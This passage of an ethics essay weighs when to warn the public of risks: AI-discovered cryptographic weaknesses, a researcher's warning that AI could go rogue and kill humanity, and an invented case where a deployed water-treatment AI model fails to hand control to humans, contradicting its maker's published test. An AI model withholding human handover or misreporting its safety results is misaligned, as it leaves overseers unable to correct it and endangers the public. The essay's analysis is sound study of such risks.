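The vagueness of the warning probably made such misunderstandings more common. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed, that it was "a big deal", and that he could not give all the details. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that experts who know more have had to promise secrecy. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems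 down. That harm also belongs in *k*, and it could be much larger than the harm from any misguided sales of bitcoin.

The number of people at risk is easier to estimate, since nearly everyone who uses the internet depends on cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* mentions bank logins, private calls, cars and a city's electrical grid. Most victims would lose money or privacy, but a few might die.

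The probability is an estimate that outsiders cannot check, and nobody has published a figure for it. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but said it did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

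The future victims can't be identified either, but that hardly matters here because the warning doesn't expose any identified person to near-certain death. Even someone who thinks statistical victims have weaker claims therefore has little to weigh against those claims.

The people warned can do a great deal. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks which encryption methods to remove. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it also suggested longer versions of some established methods as a stopgap. Ordinary people need to do very little, because reputable services and automatic updates will protect them. Martin reports that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Bitcoin is an exception because it has no central authority to order an upgrade, and the bank Standard Chartered expects this to slow its transition.

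But *e* is well below 1, because no update can protect a message that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Every month without better encryption adds to what they may eventually read. This is the strongest reason to think the public should have heard sooner.

The strongest reason for delay is that a warning can help attackers. In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed attack on HAWK, a new method for signing digital documents. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack affected no system in use, so publishing it endangered nobody. Publishing a method for attacking the encryption that banks use would be dangerous. Withholding the *names* of the weak algorithms is harder to defend. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied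 the list of methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the discovery might concern a common type called 256-bit elliptic curves. A foreign intelligence agency could make the same inference from that list.

The companies cannot repair the mathematics, so they can do little about it except warn people. They also plan to upgrade their own systems by the first half of 2027, and they say they are working on stopping their models from helping attackers. People disagree about whether the companies should also pause their research. A pause would give thieves less to steal, but the companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

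The companies were right to tell the government first, because the government could tell operators what to replace without revealing how an attack works. The NSA was a risky choice of recipient because it might have preferred to exploit the weaknesses. But it told Britain, and VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than the companies expected. The delay remains in doubt. VandeHei dates the private talks to the summer, but the companies withheld the dates needed to check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

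Suppose that announcing the discovery in the summer would have led more attackers to look for the weaknesses, raising the chance of a successful attack from 2 to 3 per cent. Suppose it would also have reduced the share of people still exposed at the time of the attack from 50 to 40 per cent. An average person's risk would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent with secrecy and 0.03 × 0.4 = 1.2 per cent without it, so secrecy was better. If an early announcement would instead have reduced the exposed share to 30 per cent, the risk without secrecy would be 0.9 per cent, and the government and the companies waited too long. These numbers are invented, and only people with access to the findings could replace them with good estimates.

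### The warning that AI could kill everyone

Axios reported that Anthropic researchers warned on 8 September 2026 that superintelligent AI could go rogue and destroy humanity, and put the odds in double digits. It named Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that he personally thought the chance was above 10 per cent within the next decade.

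Hubinger attributed the belief that AI could kill everyone to a group, but he gave "above 10 per cent" as his own estimate. It is not an official Anthropic estimate, and it sets no upper limit.

Hubinger holds a senior post at a company that builds the technology he fears, so he would not have been a mere bystander if he had kept quiet. His own work aims to make the technology safer, which puts him in a better position than a colleague who only makes models more capable, though how much better is a moral judgment. On most views, he would still have needed a stronger excuse for silence than an academic with the same opinion.

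Speaking could have harmed his career, and laws like SB 53 protect reports to officials better than public posts. The timing was also awkward for his employer. A week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies hoped for record-breaking stock market listings and wanted to assure the world that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Even if an honest opinion about the danger lowered Anthropic's share price, that would not justify withholding the opinion from investors.

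Everyone alive is at risk. Hubinger's minimum probability is more than 25 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, and the superforecasters' figure covers a much longer period.

If Hubinger is right, the difference between known and statistical victims almost disappears. The catastrophe would kill everyone, so each of us is a known potential victim with a greater than 1 in 10 chance of being killed. A patient with a disease that dangerous would expect her doctor to tell her.

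It is less clear what she could do about this danger. In the words Axios quotes, Hubinger doesn't tell readers what to do. But Axios lists several proposals before Congress, including an AI Guardrails Act, a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so an American who believed the warning could ask her senators how they would vote. People in other countries have less influence over the companies, though they could press their governments to negotiate limits.

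Suppose the warning averted one millionth of the risk. At Hubinger's 10 per cent, it would save 0.1 × 0.000001 × 8 billion = 800 lives in expectation. If 10 million people read it and each was as upset as someone facing an extra one in a million risk of death, their distress would be equivalent to losing 10 lives, so the warning would clearly be worth giving. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, it would save about 30 lives, which is still more than 10. If it averted only one ten-millionth of the risk, it would save 80 lives on Hubinger's figure and 3 on the superforecasters', and he and they would disagree about whether he should have spoken.

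The warning could also have backfired, but it was less likely than some other warnings to start a race, because Hubinger described a system that might kill its owners along with everyone else.

Hubinger therefore seems to have been right to speak. That does not settle whether people who believe such a warning have done enough if they keep building. The people they warned cannot avoid the harm and have not accepted the risk, so the answer depends on whether stopping would be worse.

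For Hubinger himself, it might be. He cannot halt Anthropic by resigning. If his research lowers the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, which is an excellent reason to stay. That reason would be much weaker if the company would do the same research without him.

Anthropic can stop building, so to justify continuing it has to argue that a careful competitor makes the race safer. If the risk is 10 per cent while it competes and would be 11 per cent without it, competing saves an expected 80 million lives, but if the risk would be 9 per cent without it, competing causes as many expected deaths. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the company has a large financial interest in the first.

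A company in that position should do more than let its researchers speak frankly. It should show outsiders its evidence that competing reduces the risk, and seek limits that would bind its rivals too. It should also give up any work that makes its models more capable without helping it make them safer or influence other companies. Anthropic's chief executive called for a collective slowdown four days after Hubinger's warning, and the company later delayed training its next model. Those steps went beyond a warning, but they do not settle whether Anthropic should be building such models at all.

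### An invented case: the test the model no longer passes

Suppose a company sells an AI model that runs water treatment plants. The company has published a safety test of whether the model hands control to a human when two sensors disagree, and reported that the model always does. An employee in customer support repeats the test on the version customers now use, and the model fails 3 times in 100. She tells the safety team. Telling them takes her ten minutes and is plainly her duty. They reply that the next version, due in six months, will fix the problem. She now has to decide whether to tell the water companies and their regulator.

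The company is like the builder who called her bridge safe, because its published result may have persuaded plant managers to stop watching the sensors themselves. The employee neither built the model nor vouched for it, so her silence would allow harm rather than cause it. These moral judgments rest on a fact that anyone can check by running the test.

The numbers in this case are invented. If the company identifies her, she will lose her job and shares worth $1 million. We again treat this loss as equivalent to 0.1 lives, so *c* is 0.1. SB 53 would not protect her, because her job has nothing to do with assessing catastrophic risks. Some plants will switch to manual control after a warning and make mistakes, so we set *k* at 0.4 lives. If the model poisons a town's water, 500 people will die. She thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of this happening in the next six months. She expects some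 plants to ignore her, so *e* is 0.4.

The warning would save 0.01 × 0.4 × 500 = 2 lives in expectation, which is four times the harm it would do (*c* + *k* = 0.5 lives). The table shows what happens if we make one number at a time less favourable to warning.

| Number changed | New value | Lives saved in expectation | *c* + *k* | Verdict | Verdict reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 0.5 | Warn | – |
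| *p* | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Stay silent | 1 in 400 |
| *e* | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Warn | 0.1 |
| *N* | 200 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Warn | 125 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | Warn | 1.6 |
| *k* | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | Warn | 1.9 |

Only the change in *p* reverses the verdict. We changed *p* by more than the other numbers because she knows least about it. She has seen the model fail a test, but she doesn't know whether the plants have separate alarms that would shut off the chemicals. If they do, and the alarms work nine times out of ten, the chance of a disaster falls to 1 in 1,000. A support employee could find out by asking a few customers how their plants are set up. She should ask before she warns anyone outside the company, but she should do it this week, because the danger lasts until the new version arrives.

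If there are no alarms, she still has to decide how much she must give up. The model serves 2 million people, and nobody knows which town it might poison. The warning would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in a million, which is worth $10 to each of them at our exchange rate. On the ex ante view, her $1 million loss may outweigh any number of claims that small. Anyone who counts the two expected deaths directly will find her silence harder to excuse, though some would still not require her to lose nearly everything she has. An anonymous report to the regulator would make *c* very small and so avoid most of this disagreement.

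She should also be careful what she publishes. The public does not need to know exactly which sensor fault confuses the model, although the plants and the regulator do. If she told a newspaper, a saboteur could cause that fault, and *e* might become negative.

A warning is enough from her, because she cannot change the model, but not from the company, which could restore the earlier version that passed the test. Suppose restoring it would avert 95 per cent of the harm, compared with 40 per cent for a warning, and cost $2 million, equivalent to 0.2 lives. It would then save 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.4) × 500 = 2.75 more lives than a warning. The company should restore the old version the same day and correct its published result.

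| Case | Main facts | Main estimates | Main moral judgment | Question on which it turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The companies told the government first and withheld their methods | How soon attackers could use the weaknesses | How much risk secrecy may impose on people who don't know about it | Did the months of secrecy protect more people than they exposed? |
| Extinction warning | Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent within a decade | The true risk, and how Anthropic's work affects it | Whether a company may run such a risk without people's consent | Does the company make catastrophe less likely by continuing to build? |
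| Failed safety test (invented) | The model fails a test its maker says it passes | All five numbers, especially *p* | How much an employee must give up | How likely is the fault to poison anyone? |
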